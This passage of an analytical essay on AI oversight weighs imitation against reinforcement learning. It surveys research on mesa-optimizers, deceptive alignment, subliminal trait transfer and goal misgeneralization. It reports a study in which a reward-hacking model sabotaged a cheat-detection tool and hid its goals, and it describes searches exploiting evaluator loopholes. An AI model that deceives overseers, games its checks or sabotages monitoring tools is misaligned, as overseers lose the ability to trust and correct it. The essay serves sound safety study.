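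The teacher in distillation should also know more than the student. It has more time and many copies of the current assistant, and it can usually explain how it reached an answer. In Hubinger's version of imitative amplification, with periodic checks during training, the overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model learns to imitate. But he added that the model could end up stronger than those targets if it found a much more compact way to do the same work, and that training needs such compression to be competitive. The overseer is therefore guaranteed to be at least as strong as the targets, but not necessarily as strong as the trained model.

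The same confusion arose when Christiano discussed informed oversight. A questioner understood distillation as turning a slow, capable overseer into a faster, less capable agent, and couldn't see why the agent would know something the overseer didn't. Christiano answered that informed oversight is the step meant to make the overseer more capable "in the stronger sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows".

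With a commissioned model, the overseer lacks a teacher's advantage from the start. It has the measurements and may understand chemistry much better than the predictor does, but it has no answer of its own that it trusts more than the predictor's.

### Flaws in the signal and when to stop

A small example shows how the training objective changes what a flaw in the overseer's judgement can do. Suppose the overseer answers a question with A 90 per cent of the time and with B the rest of the time. There is also a misleading answer, C, which the overseer would never write but would rate very highly if it saw it. The ratings are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.95 for C. Let π(A) be the probability that the network answers A, and so on. Training by imitation minimizes

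−[0.9 log π(A) + 0.1 log π(B)],

which is lowest when the network says A 90 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent of the time, and C never. Training on approval maximizes

0.8 π(A) + 0.7 π(B) + 0.95 π(C),

which is highest when the network always says C. The overseer has the same weakness in both cases, but only training on approval rewards the network for finding it.

This protection disappears if the overseer itself searches for the answer it rates highest, because the student may then be copying C. A participant in the discussion of informed oversight noted that the student would have to learn some facts about C to find it with far less computation than the original search. An overseer who knew what the student knew might use those facts to recognize that C was bad. DeepSeek's small model learned more by imitating R1 than from its own reinforcement learning, which shows that imitation can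 transfer much of what a search produces.

Even a harmless agent can learn to exploit the overseer. In another forum exchange, a critic imagined an agent thinking about something unrelated to attacking anyone, in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training reinforces that line of thought because it earns a high reward. The pressure to exploit the flaw comes from the training process, so an overseer who looks for hostile plans in the agent's thinking will find none. The critic was much more optimistic about a design that used imitation to answer questions and reinforcement learning only to make the model transparent. A change at Ought, a research organization that studied how people can split up tasks, had prompted the exchange. Ought had moved from having people compose answers to having them evaluate answers, which suggests training on evaluations.

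The reply was that training is gradual, so developers could save models along the way and binary-search for the last one the overseer could still vouch for. With 1,024 saved models, this takes about ten inspections, provided oversight never starts working again after it has failed. The critic doubted that training would always be gradual, because a future method might predict where a series of small changes was heading and jump straight there.

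Imitation also has a natural stopping point. In the example, its loss can't fall below about 0.33, so a network that has reached that value can't improve on it. A reward for approval or measured success may have no known maximum, so more training keeps searching for an answer that scores higher than C, and someone has to decide when to stop. An overseer that commissions the model can decide this case by case, whereas distillation usually follows a schedule that developers set in advance. The commissioned model may therefore be easier to control in this respect, but only if the overseer can tell when a higher reward no longer means a better answer.

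### What each method needs from informed oversight

The questioner asked Christiano whether the overseer would still need to know everything the agent knows if developers trained the agent by supervised learning (here, imitation). Christiano said it would, but for only one of the two purposes that informed oversight serves in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs informed oversight to get the objective right, because the reward depends on judging what the agent did, whereas imitation trains the student to match the overseer's own answer, so nobody has to judge the student's. Both methods need informed oversight to guard against hidden optimizers, because developers who search for inputs on which a model misbehaves have to recognize bad behaviour.

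Imitation therefore makes the overseer's task easier but doesn't remove it. The questioner wondered why anyone would give up this advantage. Developers normally choose reinforcement learning because nobody can demonstrate the task, because ratings are cheaper to get than demonstrations, or because they want to outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seems to apply when an amplified overseer can already demonstrate the task at the desired level. Another participant answered that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less computation than copying the overseer. Christiano said he didn't see how imitation could be competitive unless reinforcement learning added no value, in which case nobody would need to worry about it.

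The questioner also doubted that an agent with such an overseer would match an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Since the overseer's judgements take so much computation, the agent might learn a rough model of the overseer and search for actions that the model rates highly. Each action would take longer to test than under a simple reward, so the agent could test fewer. It might also find actions that exploit errors in the model, even where the real overseer would have judged correctly.

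Process-based reinforcement learning, which rewards actions based on the overseer's evaluation of them rather than their results, lies between the two methods. In a later forum exchange, a defender of this approach said it had roughly the same risks as imitation but was more likely to be competitive, because imitation impairs performance and creates artifacts. He also argued that banning reinforcement learning would leave other routes to reward hacking, such as planning against a learned model or predicting which actions will earn a high reward.

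The other participant accepted this only if the evaluation stays small. If the overseer discusses a plan with a large group of people and AI assistants before rating it, the plan already has consequences in that conversation, and training rewards plans that steer the conversation well. A guest on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, described a similar limit. When training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, it no longer encourages an agent to tamper with its reward over several steps, at least if the overseer doesn't understand the scheme and so doesn't approve of the early moves. The agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step. The example of A, B and C has only one step, so this kind of training would still favour C.

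### One network and three losses

The molecular predictor makes the comparison concrete, because developers can train the same network in three ways. Let m be a molecule and f(m) the network's prediction of the energy needed to break a certain bond. The amplified overseer's own answer is h(m), the laboratory's measurement is y(m), and R is the overseer's rating of whatever the network submits. The three losses are

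imitation: (f(m) − h(m))²
approval: −R
measurement: (f(m) − y(m))².

Suppose the true energy is 400 kilojoules per mole, but the overseer overlooks a nearby fluorine atom and estimates 420. A perfect imitator also outputs 420 and has a loss of zero. A network trained on measurements predicts 400 if the instrument is accurate, or 405 if the instrument always reads 5 too high.

What training on approval teaches the network depends on what the network submits. Suppose it submits only a number, and the overseer works out 420 before looking, then rates the number by how close it is to 420. The best answer is again 420, so approval and imitation have the same optimum. Their optima differ when the network can also influence how the overseer rates, for example by adding a written explanation. The overseer might rate an answer of 420 with no explanation 7 out of 10, and an answer of 450 with a persuasive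 but false explanation 9 out of 10. The network would then learn to answer 450.

| Loss | What training rewards | What the overseer can compare it with | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Giving the overseer's number | Its own worked answer | The overseer's mistakes, or a copy that fails on unfamiliar molecules |
| Approval | Getting a high rating | Its own estimate and any steps it can check | An explanation that persuades without being true |
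| Measurement | Giving the laboratory's number | New measurements | A fault in the instrument, or a pattern that holds only for the molecules measured |

Measurements seem the best choice for this task. New measurements can expose the overseer's neglect of fluorine, which imitation would preserve, but they can still miss rare errors. If the predictor is badly wrong about one molecule in a thousand, a test on 500 molecules has about a 61 per cent chance of including none of those molecules.

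Training a network to match measurements isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because developers give the network the right number for every training molecule. They could turn it into reinforcement learning by having the network guess a value f(m) for each molecule m and giving it a reward of −(f(m) − y(m))², where y(m) is the measured value. Training would be less efficient, but the best possible predictor would be the same. The name of the training method therefore matters less than whether the network's predictions can change the values they are scored against, and here they can't, because predicting the energy of a bond doesn't change it.

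A network-defence agent can affect its score by switching off a detector. The signal here also comes from the world, but through equipment the agent can tamper with. An agent that learns to cheat this way may also behave worse in other settings, which would make the original flaw more harmful.

### What distillation can pass on unseen

The comparison so far assumes that a student learns from the overseer's answers only what those answers contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where they found that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the earlier paper's procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and largely followed it in their own tests.

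1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love, say, cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student, starting from the same model, on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student's answers sometimes express a love of cats. Cloud and colleagues consistently found this effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals.

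Nief and colleagues obtained the effect for more animals, using 10,000 sequences for each student and asking 50 questions 100 times each. Mentions of wolves rose from 8.9 per cent of answers before training to 50.4 per cent at the best setting tried with Qwen's usual prompt. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 32 has 256,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. The effect was fragile. Mentions of wolves fell from 50.4 per cent at rank 32 to 20.8 per cent at rank 8 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

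The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. Without Qwen's usual prompt at test time, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent of its answers. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned them in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's. This fragility makes the effect a poor way to transmit a trait on purpose, but it doesn't make the trait easy to detect. An overseer who tested the second student only under Qwen's prompt would have concluded that it had no special interest in wolves.

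Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction. They estimated this direction by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the instruction and with a neutral one:

v = average of [activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction].

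The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift. Removing v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

This also explains why teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. Models represent cats in different ways, so the shift that goes with cats in one model leaves traces in its numbers that have little connection to cats in another. In one test, directions taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and it appeared with an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight but not with plain gradient descent. The two sets of experiments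 agree on this limit, at least for small open models. They can't establish what happened in the original tests on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

A different starting model may not be enough protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. It also describes a method in which researchers use a teacher with the trait to score existing data and train the student on the examples that agree with it, so the student never trains on the teacher's writing.

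Iterated amplification comes close to meeting the usual conditions for this effect. The assistants in the tree are copies of the model that developers train next, and their answers supply much of its training data. If those copies have an unwanted trait, their answers could pass it on even if people checked every answer and found nothing wrong. Developers could reduce the risk by training all the weights or starting from a different model, but using a different model may help less when the questions are broad, as they need to be for a general-purpose assistant. Researchers planted the traits deliberately in the experiments, so the results don't show that distillation creates harmful aims where none existed.

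A molecular predictor trained from scratch on laboratory measurements has no teacher model whose traits it could inherit, so in this one respect it is safer than a distilled assistant.

### Kind or degree

Distillation and reinforcement learning as a subroutine both risk producing hidden optimizers, and the difference is one of degree. Both produce an opaque network that may act differently outside its training data, and a student trained by imitation may still learn things its teacher didn't mean to teach. When the overseer is the teacher, it usually has a better answer to compare with the student's, so some failures are easier to catch.

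The objectives of reinforcement learning and imitation can differ in kind. Training on approval, or on a result the agent can influence, rewards deceiving the overseer, while imitation does not. This holds only if the overseer writes its answers without first searching for whatever it would approve of most. If it does search, the two methods differ only in how much they optimize and when. The difference would also largely disappear if the overseer really knew everything the agent knew, because its ratings would then reward the right actions.

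A commissioned model that predicts bond energies has a fixed target that it can't influence, just as a distilled assistant does. An overseer who trusts distillation therefore has little reason to refuse the predictor, as long as the measurements are sound. The network-defence agent needs a separate argument because it can earn its reward by interfering with the detectors.

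## Do search and outcome training produce hidden optimizers?

Even if a network-defence agent couldn't tamper with its detectors, training might still turn it into a hidden optimizer. That worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: that training produces networks that plan internally, that they plan for a different objective from the one developers trained them on, and that they pursue this objective against the people or the system running them.

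### What counts as an optimizer

Evolution is the usual example of a process that produced optimizers with aims of their own, or daemons. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* adds that human goals at first tracked reproduction fairly well, and stopped doing so reliably once people began to build up and share ideas. Arbital wants at least one of these conditions to hold wherever an AI optimizes anything:

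- The optimization is too weak to produce a daemon, and developers know it.
- The candidates come from a space too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the search.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating anything else that reasons.
- The AI creates only agents that share all its goals and safety properties.

A search over firewall configurations meets the condition about restricted candidates, because a list of ports and permissions can't plan. Arbital guesses that a three-layer network without loops is also safe if it has fewer than a trillion neurons. The Arbital article also judged existing systems too weak to produce daemons, but it dates from about 2016, according to the forum wiki page *mesa optimization*.

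*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and if it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues prefer this term to "daemon", which invites comparisons with people.

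A mesa-optimizer can have exactly the objective its developers intended. Whether a neural network is a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, so watching a network-defence agent do its job isn't enough to tell whether it is one.

### When training would favour a planner

Training can tune a network's responses in advance, or it can build a network that works out a response when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs uses up f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning, which training has to spread over all N situations. The best choice is the x for which

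(P − f(x)) / N + x

is largest.

Suppose training supplies P = 10,000 bits in total, and each bit of internal search takes 1,000 of them to build. A network that relies entirely on its own search then gets 10 bits in every situation. Tuning alone gives 100 bits per situation if there are 100 situations, but only 1 bit if there are 10,000. In this model, varied environments therefore favour internal search, though Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

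They also expect a preference for simple networks to favor planners. A network could solve one very long maze by storing every turn, but a general method for finding paths may have a shorter description. Memory also favors planners, because a planner can save intermediate results. The presence of people may too, since a network that predicts people has to represent how they choose among options and could reuse that machinery for its own choices. However, gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a planner if a partial one is useless.

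By these criteria, the bond-energy predictor is unlikely to be a planner. It makes one kind of prediction, does not model other agents and stores nothing between molecules. The network-defence agent faces attackers who change their methods, and it would do better if it could predict them.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many narrow systems instead of one general system. They also suggest writing the search into the program by hand, as AlphaGo Zero's programmers did, so that the network has less need to learn its own. An overseer could likewise run the search itself and use a trained model only to score the candidates. The model could still misjudge candidates unlike those in its training data, but the overseer could see what the search is comparing.

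### Same score, different objective

Suppose an agent learns to get through mazes where every door is red and earns a reward at each one. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would get identical scores. If the doors were blue and the furniture red, the door-seeker would go to the doors and the red-seeker would competently go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call a planner pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not everywhere. The red-seeker is one example, and the agent that protects a network by keeping its traffic low is another.

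Training may be biased toward such stand-ins even when it could in principle rule them out. Many objectives usually fit the data, but developers intended only one. A stand-in also takes less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Because children evolved to dislike pain, they can avoid stubbing their toes without that calculation. This complicates one remedy, penalizing networks that take long to compute. The penalty makes internal search less likely to emerge, but any planner that still appears is more likely to pursue a stand-in.

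Some pseudo-aligned planners behave well only because they are mistaken. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans a room well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Amplification is meant to give assistants more knowledge in every round, so a subroutine like this could pass its checks for several rounds and then fail because the improved system around it had corrected its false belief.

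The robot and the maze agent aren't trying to defeat anybody. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a planner that learns what the training objective is and pursues it only because doing so helps with some other objective. The planner has to know something about its own training, and its own objective has to extend beyond the current task, or it would gain nothing by waiting to act on it.

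### Would the smallest circuit be safe?

If deception takes extra computation, developers might remove it by selecting for efficiency. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, framed this as the question of whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon.

Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon that predicts well in order to survive selection has to work out that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could predict without that reasoning, and so couldn't decide to stop. But it is hard to prove that the smaller circuit exists. The obvious proof would show how to extract the useful part of any daemon, but a daemon's computation could be scrambled, as in cryptography, so that no efficient procedure can do this. Christiano also didn't think the answer would matter much in itself,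 because almost all realistic training favours simple programs over fast ones.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued for the opposite answer.

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them trains a model on the data for each task and then runs the model.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the model it trains is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random.
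4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it sometimes produces deceptive behaviour.

The circuit wastes no gates, but the fastest way for it to find a model may produce one that is slower than necessary, so a guarantee about the circuit doesn't extend to the models it trains. Similarly, if an overseer commissions a subroutine that keeps learning while it runs, a guarantee about the subroutine doesn't extend to what it learns.

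A commenter asked why the circuit would train anything when it could contain the right responses from the start. Hubinger answered that stored responses take up more room with every task, while a learning method stays the same size. For example, a circuit that has to find the lowest point of any convex function would do better to follow the slope than to look up the answer in a vast table. The commenter agreed about the table but still suspected that good direct heuristics would beat learning. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property. The proof shows that a question about many tasks is equivalent to a question about one, and the rest of the argument depends on the supposition in the second step. The argument therefore rules out a general guarantee only for someone who already believes that fast training sometimes produces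 deceptive models.

Another objection is that real training doesn't search for small circuits. Developers fix a network's size and running time beforehand, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights.

A minimal circuit can also contain a hostile planner that training didn't invent. If developers train a circuit to predict an opponent who knows about the training, the opponent can play in a misleading style during training and change later. Even the smallest accurate circuit will have copied the misleading style. A network-defence agent that learns from live attacks is exposed to this, whereas a molecule can't change its behaviour to mislead a predictor.

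### Programs that contain agents

Christiano was more confident that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts using every possible program. It discards programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and gives each remaining n-bit program a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs dominate.

Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few rules can produce very complex patterns. Agents might evolve in some of these universes and realize that somebody elsewhere is using such programs to make decisions. They could make their universe's output match the data until an important prediction came up, and then change it to get what they wanted. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the shortest honest one, it would start with about a million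 times as much weight.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that no program can compute Solomonoff induction. Agents inside a program therefore couldn't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in a strict sense, so it is unclear how they would learn what to manipulate. Others have doubted that programs containing such agents would make up most of the weight.

Christiano himself attributed the problem to "too much compute". The argument depends on programs that can run long enough for a civilization to develop, and a network that predicts a bond energy in a fraction of a second can't do that. The argument is a good reason for an overseer not to search over programs with unlimited running time, but it has little bearing on an ordinary trained model.

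### When something captures the search

A search can also go wrong even when none of its candidates is a planner. In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, johnswentworth (2020) compares gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hillside, affected only by the slope directly beneath it. Bumps push the ball in different directions, and it ends up following whichever ones steer it best. If bumps that have steered it once tend to keep doing so, the ball may eventually roll between high walls that keep it from reaching much lower ground.

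His clearest example is the origin of life. Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy through small random changes, with barriers between states. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, and these copies then evolved. Similarly, managers in a company may choose projects that make them look good, including changes to how the company evaluates managers.

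A forum user tested the idea with a simple function for gradient descent to minimize:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε[x₁s₁(x) + … + x₁₆s₁₆(x)].

The first term rewards steady progress along x₀. Each s is a repeating pattern of hills that grows stronger as the search moves further in that pattern's direction. With ε at 0.0025, the search made good progress for about 2,500 steps. Then a combination of patterns began to divert the search, which made those patterns stronger. After about 4,000 steps, the search was stuck in a valley.

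The function's designer had built the feedback into it and didn't know how often anything similar happens in real training. One commenter doubted that the patterns had competed, since the search might simply have caught on the first suitable ridge. johnswentworth couldn't say which properties of a search trigger the process.

Getting stuck in a local optimum looks like the most manageable of the theoretical dangers for an overseer. A stuck search mostly wastes time. Developers can also restart it from an earlier point or run several searches from different starting points, which isn't possible in chemistry.

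### Does checking need only easier searches?

Christiano argued that an overseer can catch a daemon if it can split up the work of understanding the daemon's plans, and that this requires only easier searches than the one that found the daemon. Counting computation partly supports him. Suppose a search tests 2⁴⁰ programs and runs each for 2²⁰ steps, for a total of 2⁶⁰ steps. Any search inside one of those programs must fit into 2²⁰ steps, and any daemon it produces must fit into fewer still. The chain must therefore end in searches too small to contain anything that plans.

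But a program that runs quickly may take far longer to understand. Christiano's point about scrambled circuits also applies here, since someone could disguise a short program so thoroughly that no feasible amount of work would reveal what it does. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce programs disguised this way, unless the overseer's inspections eliminate only the programs that are easy to read.

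The more serious difficulty, which Hubinger illustrated with a lookup table, is that the search that produces harmful behaviour may be over before anyone inspects the finished network. Training could leave a network-defence agent with a habit of behaving well whenever someone examines its logs, just because developers corrected every version that lacked the habit. An overseer could understand everything the finished agent computes and find no reasoning about inspectors. To learn why the agent has the habit, the overseer would have to understand the selection that took place throughout training. That selection is the original search, so the check is no longer easier than the search it is meant to check. The defence is therefore strongest against a program that plans harm while it runs.

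### Networks that plan

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found learned planning in quite small networks.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the program's tree search, on positions where the network finds a single best line of play. Altering what the network had stored about the square of a later move in that line changed its choice of the current move far more than altering what it had stored about most other squares. A simple classifier reading the network's activations could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. So the network looks ahead in these positions, though this doesn't show that it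 compares many alternative lines as a tree search would.

The evidence from Sokoban is stronger. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. The researchers found that the agent represents, for each square, the direction from which it will step there and the direction in which it will push a box away. These representations develop into a complete route over several rounds of internal computation. The researchers could make the agent follow a different route by overwriting them. The agent also made better plans when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

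*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) describes part of the algorithm in a network of the same kind. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When two paths conflict, the strength of the network's activations determines which one survives, and these strengths work much like value estimates. Unlike a textbook search, the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position.

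These results largely establish that outcome-based training can produce internal planning that nobody asked for. They also weaken the hope that a narrow subroutine will be too simple to plan, because Sokoban is a narrow task and the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only about 1.3 million parameters. But neither Sokoban study reports a network with an objective other than solving the puzzle. The second study also gives Christiano's defence some support, since the researchers could describe the internal search in familiar terms, though only in part and after a great deal of work. These studies don't settle whether methods for inspecting networks can do this for larger models.

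### Networks that pursue something else

The standard demonstrations that a trained agent can pursue the wrong thing come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and were trained in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use.

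Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner, even though it lost reward each time and could observe the loss.

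The reward was correct in all these experiments, so the failure they show is different from a faulty detector. They don't establish that the agents were planners with the wrong objective, because nobody found a search inside them, and a habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour. The difference matters for how far the failure can go, since a planner, unlike a habit, can find new ways to reach a wrong goal. It may not matter to someone whose network has just cut off its legitimate users.

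The more recent *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for wrong goals that barely reduce reward during training. If only one level in a thousand has its coin in an unusual place, an agent that ignores the coin there loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, and training may never correct it. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The agent has a large regret in that one level, so training that minimizes the worst regret strongly penalizes this behaviour.

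"Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret" proves that nearly maximizing average reward can leave a wrong goal in place, while nearly minimizing worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) can't. In small grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy that the theory recommends. An overseer could use this approach for a narrow agent by searching for the situations where its regret is highest. But the search must be able to generate the situations that reveal the wrong goal, and the score must be right in them.

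### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, provides evidence that outcome-based training can turn a model against its overseer. The researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, mostly by training it further on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

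At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on tests for misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and when asked about its goals it often reasoned privately about hiding them. In one test it worked as a coding agent on a safety project that included a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

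Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. An overseer that tested it only by asking questions would have been badly misled. Three measures worked better:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

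The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the final misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent even though the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks. This is hard to explain if rewarding cheating by itself creates a planner with a harmful objective. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. The model did sabotage an overseer's tools, but the experiment doesn't show that a stable hidden objective caused this. The researchers also taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often this happens in normal training.

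The explanation depends on what a model has read, which limits how far the result applies to narrow subroutines. A bond-energy predictor trained only on molecules has no concept of cheating or of an overseer. A defence agent trained from scratch on network settings might learn to switch off detectors, perhaps planning several steps ahead as the Sokoban agents do when they push boxes. None of these experiments suggests that it would then sabotage unrelated work. But developers who want an agent that can read logs and write scripts will probably start from a language model. Such an agent may have a narrow job, but it has read the same kinds of text as Anthropic's model, so an overseer should expect cheating on its detectors to affect how it behaves elsewhere.

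## Can the overseer's checks withstand a powerful search?

An overseer that can't be sure of a subroutine's aims has to check its output. Christiano's reduction of search to evaluation requires that checking an answer be much easier than finding it, which is sometimes true. For example, finding a factor of 8,633 by trial division takes 24 attempts, one for each prime up to 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

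A search strains a check more than ordinary use does, because it tries many candidates and keeps whichever passes, including any that passes by mistake. How much strain a check can take depends on what does the checking. Roughly from strongest to weakest, the evaluators are:

- a proof checker, which accepts a result only if every step follows from fixed rules;
- a program that runs a candidate and measures something about it;
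- a learned score, which comes from a trained model;
- a judgement that a person reaches after AI systems have argued about the candidate.

The order of the last two is debatable because a good argument might correct a learned score. The weaker evaluators can also judge far more kinds of questions.

### Proof checkers

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. When AlphaProof meets a hard problem, it generates variants and trains on those before trying again. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring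 28 of 42 points. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that it took far longer than the contest allows.

This is outcome-based training with a powerful search, but an invalid proof earns no reward. A mistranslated practice problem does little harm, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still good practice. A participant in a forum discussion distinguished design from search by saying that a design comes with a story for why it will work, but a Lean proof comes with such a story even when a search found it.

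*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes these proofs as being as reliable as the axioms of mathematics. That is fair if the kernel has no bugs, but the formal statement may still not mean what its user intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a − b + b = a is false when a is 3 and b is 5. Or suppose an overseer asks for a proof that a firewall configuration blocks every attack. If the formal definition of an attack accidentally covers no packets, the statement is true even of a firewall that blocks nothing, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. Somebody has to read the definition, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

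The other limit is that formal proof tools can't check every claim. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaProof to check a result about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaProof translated another system's written proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Claims about a real computer network are even harder to formalize.

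### Programs that measure a result

Most of the discoveries in that paper came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It works as follows.

1. A user supplies a simple program and an evaluator, another program that returns a score.
2. A language model writes altered versions of the program.
3. The evaluator runs each version and scores it.
4. The better versions become the starting point for the next round.

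The evolving programs are usually search methods themselves. Each one gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and is scored on the quality of that object. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, out of 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. In their first experiment, they wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score. For example, if an evaluator samples a function at 1,000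 points, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 but a true area of 0.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, a rule that worked well on related problems. A program can calculate the area under such a function exactly. The rule therefore removes the candidates on which the estimate could be wrong, so the repair doesn't depend on recognizing cheats.

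More careful arithmetic also helps. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals, which they called leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. An overseer could search with the fast evaluator and check the winners with the exact one, but if the leak is large, the search may return only candidates that won because of rounding errors.

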